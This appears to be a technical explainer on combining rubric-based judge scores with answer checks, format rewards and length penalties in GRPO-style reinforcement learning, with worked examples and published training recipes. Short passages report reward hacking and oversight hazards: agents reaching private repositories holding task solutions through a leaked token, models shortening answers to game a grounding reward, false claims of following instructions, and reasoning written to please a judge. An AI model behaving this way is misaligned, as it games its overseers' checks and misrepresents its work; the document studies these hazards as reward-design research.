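# Combining rubric scores with answer checks, format rewards and length penalties in reinforcement learning

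## The rewards being combined and how training uses them

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a prompt, a grader scores them, and training updates the model's weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers call the model being trained the policy and each response sampled from it a rollout. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a short program that checks whether an answer is correct. No such program exists for essays, advice or medical explanations, so a second language model often grades them.

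Developers usually care about more than correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists style, consistency and the length of the reasoning or the answer as other qualities worth rewarding, and a program that only marks answers right or wrong does not determine how much each should count. Many training runs therefore use several graders to score the same model. These commonly include an answer check, a format reward, a length penalty and a rubric score.

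### Four graders on one problem

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, includes a problem that an early version of the model worked on. The task was to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$ for a number $a$ greater than 1. The equation reduces to $x^2 + x + 1 - a = 0$. A square root cannot be negative, so only the positive root counts, and the answer is $(\sqrt{4a - 3} - 1)/2$.

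An **answer check** is a program that compares the final answer with the known one and returns right or wrong, usually as 1 or 0. Comparing characters would not be enough here, because a correct response could also write $\sqrt{a - 3/4} - 1/2$. The usual remedy, described in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), is to parse the answer into a symbolic expression, simplify it and test whether it is equivalent to the reference. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, avoided the difficulty by using a language model to rewrite its problems so that every answer became an integer. Where the original answer had the form $(a + \sqrt{b})/c$, the new question asked for $a + b + c$. For programming tasks, the check runs the code against test cases.

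A **format reward** uses a simple rule to give credit for required tags, fields or answer boxes. DeepSeek's model earned this reward by enclosing its reasoning between designated opening and closing tags. The answer check also required a specific format, because the program could only find a final answer in a specified place, such as a box. A format check for the square-root problem might require both the tags and the box, but it would give the same reward if the mathematics between the tags were nonsense.

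A **length penalty** is any term that lowers the reward for long responses. DAPO's penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), then rises linearly to one full point at 20,480. A response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. Other designs set a target length instead of a maximum. In *How2Everything* (2026), a project on teaching models to write how-to instructions, the length reward is highest near the length of a reference answer and decays exponentially outside a band around it.

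The **rubric score** comes from a judge, a language model that evaluates the response against a written list of criteria. There are several ways to turn those criteria into a number.

### How a rubric becomes a number

The reference case is the work of Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, at the company Scale AI. Each prompt has its own list of criteria. Criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the judge returns a verdict $c_j$ of 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The score is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

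$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The division keeps the score between 0 and 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria does not have a higher maximum reward than a prompt with seven.

A rubric for the square-root problem might give four points for reducing the equation to the correct quadratic, three for explaining why $x$ cannot be negative, two for showing every step, and one for substituting the result back into the original equation. A response that does everything except the substitution scores (4 + 3 + 2)/10 = 0.9. The rubric has no criterion for the correct final answer because the answer check already covers that.

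Gunjal and colleagues worked with questions in medicine and science, where a good response has to do several things. For a prompt about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours, the essential criteria are that the response applies the dosing formula and recommends about 150 milliequivalents. A less important criterion is that it explains why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. Stronger language models wrote these rubrics from reference answers and labelled each criterion, which determined its weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls, which are common errors to avoid, 0.9. Pitfalls were worded positively ("avoids misinformation"), so a response earns credit when it avoids the error. Other projects give errors negative points. *CLR-voyance* (2026), on hospital decision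 support, adds up the points of all criteria that hold, divides by the total of the positive points, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. They also tried implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees all the criteria with their labels and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales. Implicit aggregation did better overall in their experiments. Explicit weights are easier to inspect and control, but the team found them brittle and hard to tune.

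The best rubric variant beat a judge that gave only an overall rating by up to 31 per cent, in relative terms, on the medical benchmark HealthBench and by 7 per cent on the multiple-choice science test GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond figure is more reliable because that test has an answer key, while GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded HealthBench.

An answer check is formally a rubric with one criterion and a program as the judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) extends this idea to longer rubrics, using programs to judge the criteria that a program can decide. In practice, programs and judge models make different kinds of errors. A program fails in fixed ways that an engineer can find in its code. Judge models have biases, and Wolfe lists several in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, including higher scores for longer responses and for responses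 that the judge itself wrote.

### Four responses to the same prompt

Suppose the policy produces four rollouts for the square-root problem.

| Response | Final answer | Format | Rubric score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | valid | 0.5 | 3,000 |
| B | correct | valid | 0.9 | 9,000 |
| C | wrong | valid | 0.9 | 3,000 |
| D | wrong | malformed | 0.3 | 3,000 |

A finds the quadratic and checks its result by substitution, but it skips steps and never explains why it dropped the negative root, so it gets 5 points out of 10. B is three times as long and explains everything, leaving out only the final check, and the judge gives it 0.9. C uses the same sound method as B but makes a sign error in the last line, writing $4a + 3$ instead of $4a - 3$. Like B, it leaves out the substitution check, which would have exposed the error, so the judge also gives it 0.9. D earns 3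 points for noting that $x$ cannot be negative, but its algebra goes wrong early, and its wrong answer appears in the running text without a box.

In this group, the answer check scores A and B highest, the rubric scores B and C highest, and a strict enough length penalty would lower only B's score. Which responses training reinforces depends on how these scores are then processed.

### The GRPO update, step by step

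Most of the work on combined rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Any such method needs a baseline, an estimate of how good a response to the prompt would ordinarily be, to tell good responses from average ones. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. GRPO instead estimates it from the other responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the second network.

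First, the policy samples a group of rollouts for one prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 per prompt, and DeepSeek-R1, DAPO and Gunjal and colleagues used 16. Second, the graders give each rollout a single number $r_i$. With the answer check alone, the four responses get 1, 1, 0 and 0.

Third, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean $\mu$. Here the mean is 0.5, which leaves +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Fourth, it divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, which is also 0.5:

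$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The resulting advantages are +1 for A and B and −1 for C and D. An answer check that returns 1 or −1, as DAPO's does, gives the same advantages, because the two steps cancel any rescaling of the whole reward.

The standard deviation here is the square root of the sum of squared differences divided by the group size, four, as defined in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Some published figures use one less than the group size as the divisor, which would give advantages of ±0.87 for this group. That is why *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports ±0.71 for a pair of rollouts where dividing by the group size gives ±1.

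Dividing by the standard deviation amplifies rare outcomes. If one rollout in sixteen is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each of the fifteen failures gets −0.26. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) subtracts the mean but skips this division, which would leave our four responses at ±0.5. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that the real difference between several differently named algorithms is how they treat the standard deviation.

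Fifth, every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of each token in A and B and lowers it for each token in C and D. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go. At a common setting, if a token's probability starts at 0.01, the update stops raising it once it reaches 0.012.

This last step is crude, because all 3,000 of C's tokens get −1 even though its derivation is sound up to the final line. To measure how often this happens, Xie and colleagues split 1,000 solutions from an 8-billion-parameter model into steps and had each step judged separately. In solutions with a right answer, 18.2 per cent of the steps were wrong but would have earned credit. In solutions with a wrong answer, 49.9 per cent of the steps were correct but would have been penalised. Folding a rubric score into the same single number does not fix this, because it changes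 how much credit a response gets but not which parts of the response get it.

Length also affects the update, even without a length penalty. The original GRPO averages over the tokens within each response and then over responses, so a token in B carries a third of the weight of a token in A. DAPO averages over all the tokens in the group at once, so every token counts equally and B, with 9,000 of the group's 18,000 tokens, accounts for half of the update.

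### Why a group with identical rewards teaches nothing

If all four responses are correct, each reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every difference from the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are then 0, and the rewards don't push the policy in any direction. The same happens when all four responses are wrong, so the policy learns nothing from the rewards even when every response to the prompt failed.

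Groups in which every rollout earns the same reward become more common as training succeeds. During DAPO's development, the number of prompts that the policy always solved kept rising, so fewer prompts in each batch contributed to training. DAPO therefore discards prompts on which every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50 per cent when this step was added as the last of several changes. Trainers now routinely track such groups, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open library, logs the share of samples that fall in them.

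Adding a second grader can also separate solutions that all get the same reward from the answer check, which is one of the main arguments for combining rewards. Tao and colleagues make this argument for the scores of a learned reward model, and it applies to rubrics too. If four correct solutions have rubric scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the update can favour the better explanations. But in such groups the direction of learning depends only on the judge's scores, and nothing corrects them if they are wrong.

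The same arithmetic applies to each part of a combined reward. When every rollout in a group has the required tags, the format reward adds the same constant to all of them, and subtracting the group's mean reward removes it.

### Two kinds of mixing

"Combining rewards" can mean two different things, and they raise different problems.

In the first kind, several graders score the same response. According to Liu and colleagues, the common practice is to add the rewards and run GRPO on the sum. DeepSeek gave accuracy and format equal weight when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1 that was trained by reinforcement learning alone. Xie and colleagues give accuracy a weight of 0.9 and format 0.1. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, blends a right-or-wrong answer reward with a rubric score and adds a format reward. All these rewards feed into the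 same group mean, so a point that C gains from the rubric raises the mean against which A and B are measured. The reward that varies most within the group tends to decide the ranking, which is a problem of scale. A designer may also want a gate that withholds all rubric credit from wrong answers.

In the second kind, different prompts in the same run have different graders. A maths problem goes to the answer check and a request for advice goes to a judge. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage that covered more than 20 tasks in this way. Some had rule-based rewards, some had a model that compared the response with a reference answer, and others had a reward model trained on human preferences. GRPO compares a rollout only with others for the same prompt, so it never averages a rubric score for advice with an answer-check score for maths. Training still adds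 up the updates from both tasks in a batch, so learning one may help or harm the other.

Software makes it easy to do both without noticing. Hugging Face's trainer accepts a list of reward functions and adds up their weighted results. Mintlify's guide to the trainer, *grpo trainer*, shows that a function can also return an empty value for prompts it doesn't apply to, and the sum then skips that function.

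DeepSeek-V3.2 used both kinds of mixing in one stage. Its reasoning and agent tasks had a rule-based outcome reward, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language, while each general prompt had its own rubric. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models with GRPO, each on its own domain, and then training a single model to match the output probabilities of more than ten of them. The final stage therefore no longer uses the second kind of mixing. The specialists still use the first kind, because their training includes length penalties that vary with how much reasoning each is meant to do.

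## Deciding which reward judges what

Before adding scores, a designer has to decide which grader will score correctness and which will score quality. This is easy for the square-root problem because a program can check for the one right answer, so the judge only has to grade the explanation. A response to the sodium bicarbonate question can recommend the right dose in many different wordings, so a judge usually has to grade both correctness and quality.

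Many prompts fall in between. A competition problem may have a single right answer that is a list, a set of functions or an expression with several equivalent forms, and a program may reject a correct response that it can't parse. Whether a program or a model should judge such prompts depends on how often each accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects right ones.

### How often answer checks and reward models err

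Tao and colleagues, at Meta, compared graders on 250 maths problems that are hard to verify. Half were mostly Olympiad questions with complicated answer formats. The other half were questions that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved less than 5 per cent of the time. Three models each answered every problem, giving 750 responses.

Recall is the share of correct responses that a grader accepts. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts.

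| Grader | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule (math_reward in verl, an open training library) | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| Math-Verify library, called directly | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| Best rule (math_verify in verl) | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Language model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
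| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

These percentages fit a split of 386 correct responses and 364 wrong ones. With that split, the strict rule accepted 39 correct responses and one wrong one, and the best rule accepted 264 correct responses and no wrong ones. At its loosest threshold, the reward model accepted 354 correct responses and 169 wrong ones. At a threshold of 7, it accepted 241 correct responses and 66 wrong ones, so it accepted fewer correct responses and more wrong ones than the best rule.

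The reward model in this comparison, AceMath-7B-RM, is a network that outputs one score for a maths solution. It doesn't use a rubric, so its error rates don't apply to a judge that scores against written criteria.

Recall also varies widely among the three rules, from 10 to 68 per cent. The Math-Verify library, for example, had trouble with mismatched orderings, such as a list compared with a set. An engineer who sees low rewards on problems like these should read some rejected responses before adding a judge, because a better parser may recover many of them.

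Recall should be higher on problems with integer answers, since Tao and colleagues deliberately used awkward answers. The best rule accepted none of the 364 wrong responses, but its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.8 per cent, and a training run produces far more than 364 wrong responses.

### What each error does in training

Suppose B, the thorough correct response in our group of four, writes its answer as $\sqrt{a - 3/4} - 1/2$ and the answer check wrongly rejects it. The rewards for A, B, C and D are then 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58. Training discourages B's derivation as much as D's early algebra mistake. If A had used the same form, all four rewards would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group.

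If misses were independent, then at the recall rates above the strict rule would miss both correct responses in 81 per cent of groups like this one, and the best rule would miss both in 10 per cent. The real figures are probably higher, because a model tends to write the answer in similar ways across rollouts for the same prompt.

If the grader makes a false positive and accepts C despite its sign error, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. A, B and C each get an advantage of +0.58, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. At its loosest threshold, the reward model would accept C, D or both in 71 per cent of such groups, again assuming independent errors.

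False positives are more dangerous than false negatives over a long run. False negatives waste good responses and push the policy towards answer forms the program can parse, which may do little harm. But once the policy produces a kind of wrong response that passes, every further example earns a positive advantage, so that kind becomes more common. A false-positive rate measured before training can therefore understate the rate later on.

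Tao and colleagues also trained models with each grader alone. After training on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 58.3 per cent on four tests with checkable answers when graded by the rule, and 56.4 when graded by the reward model. On 2,000 hard-to-verify problems, the reward model did better. Training with it gave 55.1, while training with the rule gave 47.4, slightly below the model's 48.2 before reinforcement learning.

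This supports using a rule where it can parse the answers and not relying on it alone where it can't. But the evidence comes mainly from one model. On a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, training with either grader gave scores within a point of each other on the checkable tests in both settings. HERO, the team's combined reward, which confines the reward model's scores to bands that the rule sets, averaged higher than either grader alone in every setting.

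Sometimes a grader returns no verdict. If the judge times out on B and the training code records a zero, the update is the same as if the judge had failed to recognize a correct answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes two remedies. When the judge refuses to score a response, training leaves that response out of the update. When a server or sandbox fails, training discards the whole group, because these failures affect long and tool-heavy responses more often, which would bias the mean of the remaining responses.

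### What published recipes use

Laboratories' reports show which rewards they use to judge what, though few give the weight of each reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the historical starting point. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describe two models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K3* (2026) covers a larger model that the company has released since.

| Recipe | Answer check | Format, language or conduct | Length | Judge or rubric | Stated weights |
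|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Rules | Reasoning tags | None | None | Accuracy and format equal |
| *Kimi K2* | Known answers, unit tests | Code checks of explicit constraints | Penalty for exceeding a token budget | Model ranks its own responses against rubrics | Undisclosed |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Rules | Language consistency | Penalty | Separate rubric for each general prompt | Undisclosed |
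| *Kimi K2.5* | Rules, graded scores for visual tasks | No separate term described | Token budget, on in alternating phases | Rubric judges, also on top of verified rewards | Undisclosed |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules, test cases | No separate term described | Different penalty for each reasoning mode | Policy judges responses against rubrics | Undisclosed |
| *K2-Horizon* | Rules, environment checks, or a judge with the known answer | Penalties for faulty tool calls | No penalty; truncated responses left out of the update | Judge checks files or rubric criteria | Tool-call penalties of 0.3 and 0.1 or 0.05; 0.25 for abstaining |

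The reward descriptions in both DeepSeek reports and both Kimi reports list the terms without giving each one's weight, so copying one of these lists isn't enough to reproduce the recipe.

All the later recipes grade responses with a program where one works and with a judge elsewhere. They differ on whether a judge should also score responses that a program has already checked. *DeepSeek-V3.2* mostly assigns the two graders to different prompts. Its search agent trained on some questions with verified answers and on separate helpfulness prompts, which a judge scored against rubrics. *Kimi K2.5* instead uses judges in addition to verified rewards for coding and search agents. The judges score qualities such as relevance, level of detail and the look of the finished product. The missing reward weights matter most in this design, because they determine whether an attractive program that fails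 its tests can outscore a plain one that passes.

A program can give partial credit. Kimi K2.5's reward for counting objects in an image depends on how far the count is from the correct number. Its reward for reading text in an image depends on how many character edits separate the output from the reference.

Two of the recipes make the policy its own judge. *Kimi K2* describes a model that compares its responses in pairs against several rubrics. The model can choose how to weigh most of the criteria, so those criteria have no fixed weights. *DeepSeek-V4* uses reinforcement learning to train the policy's judging and answering abilities together. When the policy is the judge, its bias towards its own writing can affect training. To guard against this, Kimi K2's developer, Moonshot, kept updating the judge on responses to prompts with verifiable answers. It also added a separate check for responses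 that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

### When the judge checks the answer and a program checks conduct

*K2-Horizon* describes training five specialists and merging them into one model. Rules scored the reasoning specialist's answers to code, logic and multiple-choice questions, with a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the fallback for maths and science. For the tool-use specialist, programs inspected the final state of a database and a language model made further checks. The report doesn't specify how the team combined these two kinds of checks.

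The search and knowledge-work specialists reversed the usual roles. A judge decided whether the search specialist's answer was right, or how well the knowledge-work specialist's files met the task's criteria. A program then subtracted points for malformed tool calls, calls to nonexistent tools and repeated calls. The report lists two penalty values for each specialist but doesn't specify which faults they cover. The values are 0.3 and 0.1 for search and tool use, and 0.3 and 0.05 for knowledge work.

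For search, the penalty applied only to correct responses. A correct answer with a 0.3 penalty scores 0.7, which still beats a wrong answer's 0. For knowledge work, the penalty applied to every response, and the judge's score could take any value in a range. A deliverable worth 0.6 with a 0.3 penalty scores 0.3, less than an unpenalized one worth 0.4, so a worse deliverable can earn a higher reward because its tool use was tidier.

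The instruction-following specialist also learned when to abstain from answering. On answerable questions, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.25. On questions that it should decline, abstaining earned 1 and any attempt earned 0. If a question is certain to be answerable, answering therefore has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of being right is above 25 per cent.

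If the model can't tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, its best choice depends on the chance $q$ that the question is answerable and the chance $p$ that the model would get it right if it is. Answering earns an average reward of $qp$, and abstaining earns $0.25q + (1 - q)$. At $q = 0.8$, answering earns a higher reward only if $p$ is above 0.5. At $q = 0.5$, the share of answerable questions in the training data, abstaining always earns a higher reward.

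The specialist's score for avoiding made-up answers on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 15.1 to 20.8. It didn't do this by refusing every question, since its accuracy also rose slightly, from 23.5 to 23.8.

### Pairing a rubric with executable checks

A single prompt often needs both kinds of grader. If a user asks for an apology letter of at most 200 words, a program can count the words but can't assess the tone. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits such prompts before training begins.

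For each prompt, GPT-5 wrote a weighted rubric. A smaller model extracted the explicit constraints, such as length limits, required phrases and numbers of items, and turned them into short programs. The rubric and programs stayed fixed, so every rollout in a group was scored on the same criteria. Both steps used only the prompts, with no reference answers or human ratings.

During training, a response gets up to three scores between 0 and 1. The rubric score $s_r$ is a weighted average of the judge's verdicts, with half credit for criteria that the response partly meets. The code score $s_c$ is the share of the programs that the response passes. The judge also gives an overall quality score $s_g$, because a response can tick every criterion and still fit together badly. The total is

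$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the overall score. If the prompt has no checkable constraints, $s_c$ drops out and the divisor becomes $1 + \alpha$.

Suppose the apology letter scores 0.8 on the rubric and 0.7 overall, with $\alpha = 1$. It earns 0.83 if it keeps to the word limit and 0.5 if it doesn't. Weng and colleagues lowered $\alpha$ during training, so each missed constraint reduced the reward by more. At $\alpha = 0$, the same letter would earn 0.9 or 0.4.

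Under this formula, missing the word limit would lower the reward by only a quarter as much if the prompt had four constraints, however important the limit is to the user. Because the scores are added together, a strong letter over the limit can still earn more than a weak one within it. A letter within the limit that scores 0.2 on both the rubric and overall quality earns only 0.47 at $\alpha = 1$.

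The team first tested the reward on RewardBench v2, which measures how well a grader identifies better responses. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, adding the specifications raised the overall score from 66.3 to 78.1. The largest gain was on precise instruction following, from 34.4 to 53.8, where executable checks should help most. Some of the improvement may come from GPT-5's rubrics, since GPT-5 is stronger than the judge.

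Four models then trained on 13,000 prompts with this reward, and their average scores on five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. These figures compare each model before and after training, so they don't separate the effect of the programs from that of the judge.

Executable checks, like the maths checkers, can be too strict. *K2-Horizon* describes a looser test that checks the original response and then versions without Markdown formatting or without the opening or closing line. A response that meets a constraint therefore doesn't fail because of an asterisk or a polite introduction. The reward is the share of constraints that the response satisfies.

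### Showing the judge a reference answer

A judge given the answer to the square-root problem only needs to check whether two expressions are equal. Without the answer, the judge has to solve the problem or follow every line of the derivation, and could miss a late mistake like C's.

For its search specialist, *K2-Horizon* used a judge that compared the submitted answer with the known one. Gunjal and colleagues used reference answers earlier, to write their rubrics, so a judge could get the figure of 150 milliequivalents from the criteria without seeing the full reference answer. This seems a better fit for open-ended prompts, where the reference is only one of many good responses and a judge who sees it might mark down a response simply for differing from it.

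The comparison of 750 responses gives some indirect evidence that graders do better with a reference answer. The reward model, which scored solutions without a reference, accepted between 18 and 46 per cent of the wrong ones. The language model trained to verify answers, which compares a response with the known answer, accepted 6.3 per cent. But the two graders were also trained differently, so the reference may explain only part of the gap. A cleaner test would run one grader on the same responses with and without the reference.

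The reliability of a reference answer depends on the dataset it comes from. A judge that grades against a wrong reference will reject correct responses, just as a program would. Before training, the K2-Horizon team removed reasoning problems with incorrect answers and ambiguous ones with several correct answers.

Withholding the outcome from a judge can also help avoid counting correctness twice, which happens if an answer check already rewards B for being right and the judge raises B's rubric score for the same reason. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), which deals with agents that improve as their rubrics change, includes a prompt for an "outcome-blind" judge. The judge must assess the behaviour in each criterion on its own terms, without guessing whether the task succeeded. For each violation, it must give the step number and copy the offending action word for word, so an engineer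 can check the verdict against the record.

It makes sense to show the reference to a judge that decides correctness, but not to one that grades only quality while a reliable answer check handles correctness.

### Reading the final response or the reasoning too

The policy often reasons at length before writing the response that a user would read. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to search for information and write long answers with citations, applies its rubric only to the final response. *K2-Horizon* does the same with its constraint programs. This is essential when checking a length limit, since a 200-word letter may follow thousands of words of reasoning.

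A rubric score can depend on which part of the output the judge reads. A earned 5 points out of 10, including one for substituting its result back into the equation. If that check appeared only inside the reasoning tags, a judge that reads only the final response would give A 0.4 instead of 0.5. The rubric therefore has to specify whether a criterion such as "checks the result" applies to the reasoning or to the final response.

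Having a judge read the whole search record also takes a lot of compute. By the end of training, the average record in K2-Horizon was 62,000 tokens long, and the policy had written only about 10,000 of them. The search tools had returned most of the rest. With 32 rollouts per prompt, a judge would have to read about two million tokens to score one group.

Some faults, however, are visible only in the trajectory, the full record of a model's attempt. During K2-Horizon's development, an access token in the sandboxes accidentally let agents into the team's private repositories, where they could find task solutions. Checking only the finished work wouldn't show whether a solution was copied. The judge in *When the Critic Falls Behind* reads the agent's whole sequence of actions, and *DeepSeek-V4* also describes judging whole trajectories.

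Rewarding the reasoning gives the policy an incentive to write reasoning that looks good to the judge. The text may then become less reliable as a record of how the model reached its answer. For agents, one compromise is to score the actions and their results but not the private reasoning.

A judge that reads only the final response needs a rule for separating it from the reasoning. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), which trains models to avoid unsupported claims in long answers, the training code skips the judge and gives a fixed penalty if a response lacks the tag that closes the reasoning or if the final answer is too short to judge meaningfully. The minimum length was added after early runs that rewarded only factual grounding. In those runs, responses became much shorter within a few training steps, because a response that says almost nothing contains almost no unsupported sentences.

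## Putting the rewards on a common scale

Graders return numbers on different scales. An answer check returns 0 or 1, a judge may rate a response from 1 to 10, and a learned reward model returns a raw score with no fixed range. Adding these numbers determines how much of a gain in one quality offsets a loss in another, whether or not anyone chose that tradeoff.

Suppose the judge scores the four responses to the square-root problem from 0 to 10, giving A 5 points, B and C 9 each, and D 3. Adding one point for a correct answer brings the totals to 6, 10, 9 and 3. Their mean is 7 and their standard deviation is 2.74, so the advantages are −0.37 for A, +1.10 for B, +0.73 for C and −1.46 for D. Training therefore makes C more likely and A less likely, even though A's answer is right and C's is wrong.

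If the judge's scores run from 0 to 1 instead, the totals are 1.5, 1.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the advantages become +0.58, +1.24, −0.41 and −1.40. Training now reinforces both correct responses and discourages both wrong ones, and the rubric scores only affect how strongly. A wrong response can't total more than a correct one on this scale, because a perfect rubric score and a correct answer are each worth one point.

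The judge's assessment of the responses is the same in both cases. Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO doesn't correct the mismatch, because the two rewards have already been added together by then.

### Why spread matters more than weight

Suppose a correct answer always earns one point and a perfect rubric score earns $w$ points. In this group, C's advantage becomes positive when $w$ exceeds 2. C's advantage exceeds A's when $w$ is above 2.5, and A's becomes negative when $w$ is above 3.33.

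These limits apply only to this group. If the judge had given all four responses 0.9, even a weight of 10 would have done no harm, because a reward that is the same for every response cancels out of the advantages. A reward affects the update only through its differences between responses to the same prompt, so its weight multiplied by its standard deviation within the group measures its influence better than its weight alone. The answer check's standard deviation here is 0.5. The rubric's is 0.26 on the 0-to-1 scale, which gives it about half the answer check's influence, and 2.6 on the 0-to-10 scale, which gives it about five times the answer check's influence.

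*Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, also warns that if rewards are added before they are normalized, one with high variance can dominate the advantages even when the others have substantial weights.

Each reward's influence also changes during training. When fifteen of the sixteen responses in a group are correct, the answer check's standard deviation is 0.24. At equal weights, a rubric that still had a standard deviation of 0.26 would have slightly more influence than the answer check. The weights in a published recipe therefore don't show how much each reward affected the model at each stage.

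One remedy is to rescale each reward using fixed statistics measured before training. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes this approach for a medical model whose rewards included 0-or-1 rubric verdicts and raw reward-model scores. The starting policy answers a validation set many times, and the training code records the mean and standard deviation of each reward. During training, the code subtracts that mean from each reward and divides by that standard deviation before adding the rewards.

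Fixed statistics give the weights a steadier meaning, but they describe the model before training, so a reward's influence can still drift. They also mix differences between prompts with differences between responses to the same prompt, and only the second kind affects a GRPO update. If a judge scores easy prompts high and hard ones low, the overall standard deviation will be large even if the scores within each group are nearly equal. Dividing by it would give the rubric less influence than the designer intended.

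### Normalizing each reward before adding

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), a method that recalculates the spread for every group.

Liu and colleagues begin their argument with an example of two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards. If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (using the sample standard deviation). If the other rollout earns both rewards, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the larger gap between their total rewards. Liu and colleagues argue that satisfying both goals should produce a stronger update than satisfying only one.

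Leaving out the division, as DeepSeek-V3.2 does, gives these two cases different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. But when Liu and colleagues counted the distinct sets of advantages in larger groups, this change produced only slightly more than GRPO, while GDPO produced many more.

GDPO first standardizes each reward $k$ separately within the group, using that reward's own mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$:

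$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

It then adds the results, each multiplied by its weight, to get one sum for each rollout:

$$S_i = \sum_k w_k A_{i,k}$$

Finally, it standardizes these sums across every rollout in the training batch, which covers many prompts:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{S_i - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the two-rollout example, the sums are ±0.71 when the better rollout earns one reward and ±1.41 when it earns both. The batch step divides both pairs by the same number, so the second pair stays twice as large as the first. This step is meant to stop the advantages from growing as a designer adds rewards. When Liu and colleagues left it out, training sometimes failed to converge.

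GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction. Liu and colleagues also describe three rollouts in which two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero. With equal weights, GDPO does too, contrary to what the team states, because the two standardized rewards are exact opposites and cancel. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every rollout.

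### The tool-calling experiment

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must choose the right functions and fill in their parameters. The format reward was 1 if the output had all the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the function names, parameter names and parameter values in the model's calls matched those in reference calls. Correctness could therefore change the total reward by up to six points, and format by only one.

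Each model trained for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per prompt. The team repeated each training run five times and averaged the results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
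| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both accuracy and format. Its advantage was smaller on the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, where it reached 40.87 per cent accuracy and 82.23 per cent correct format, compared with 39.20 and 81.64 per cent for GRPO.

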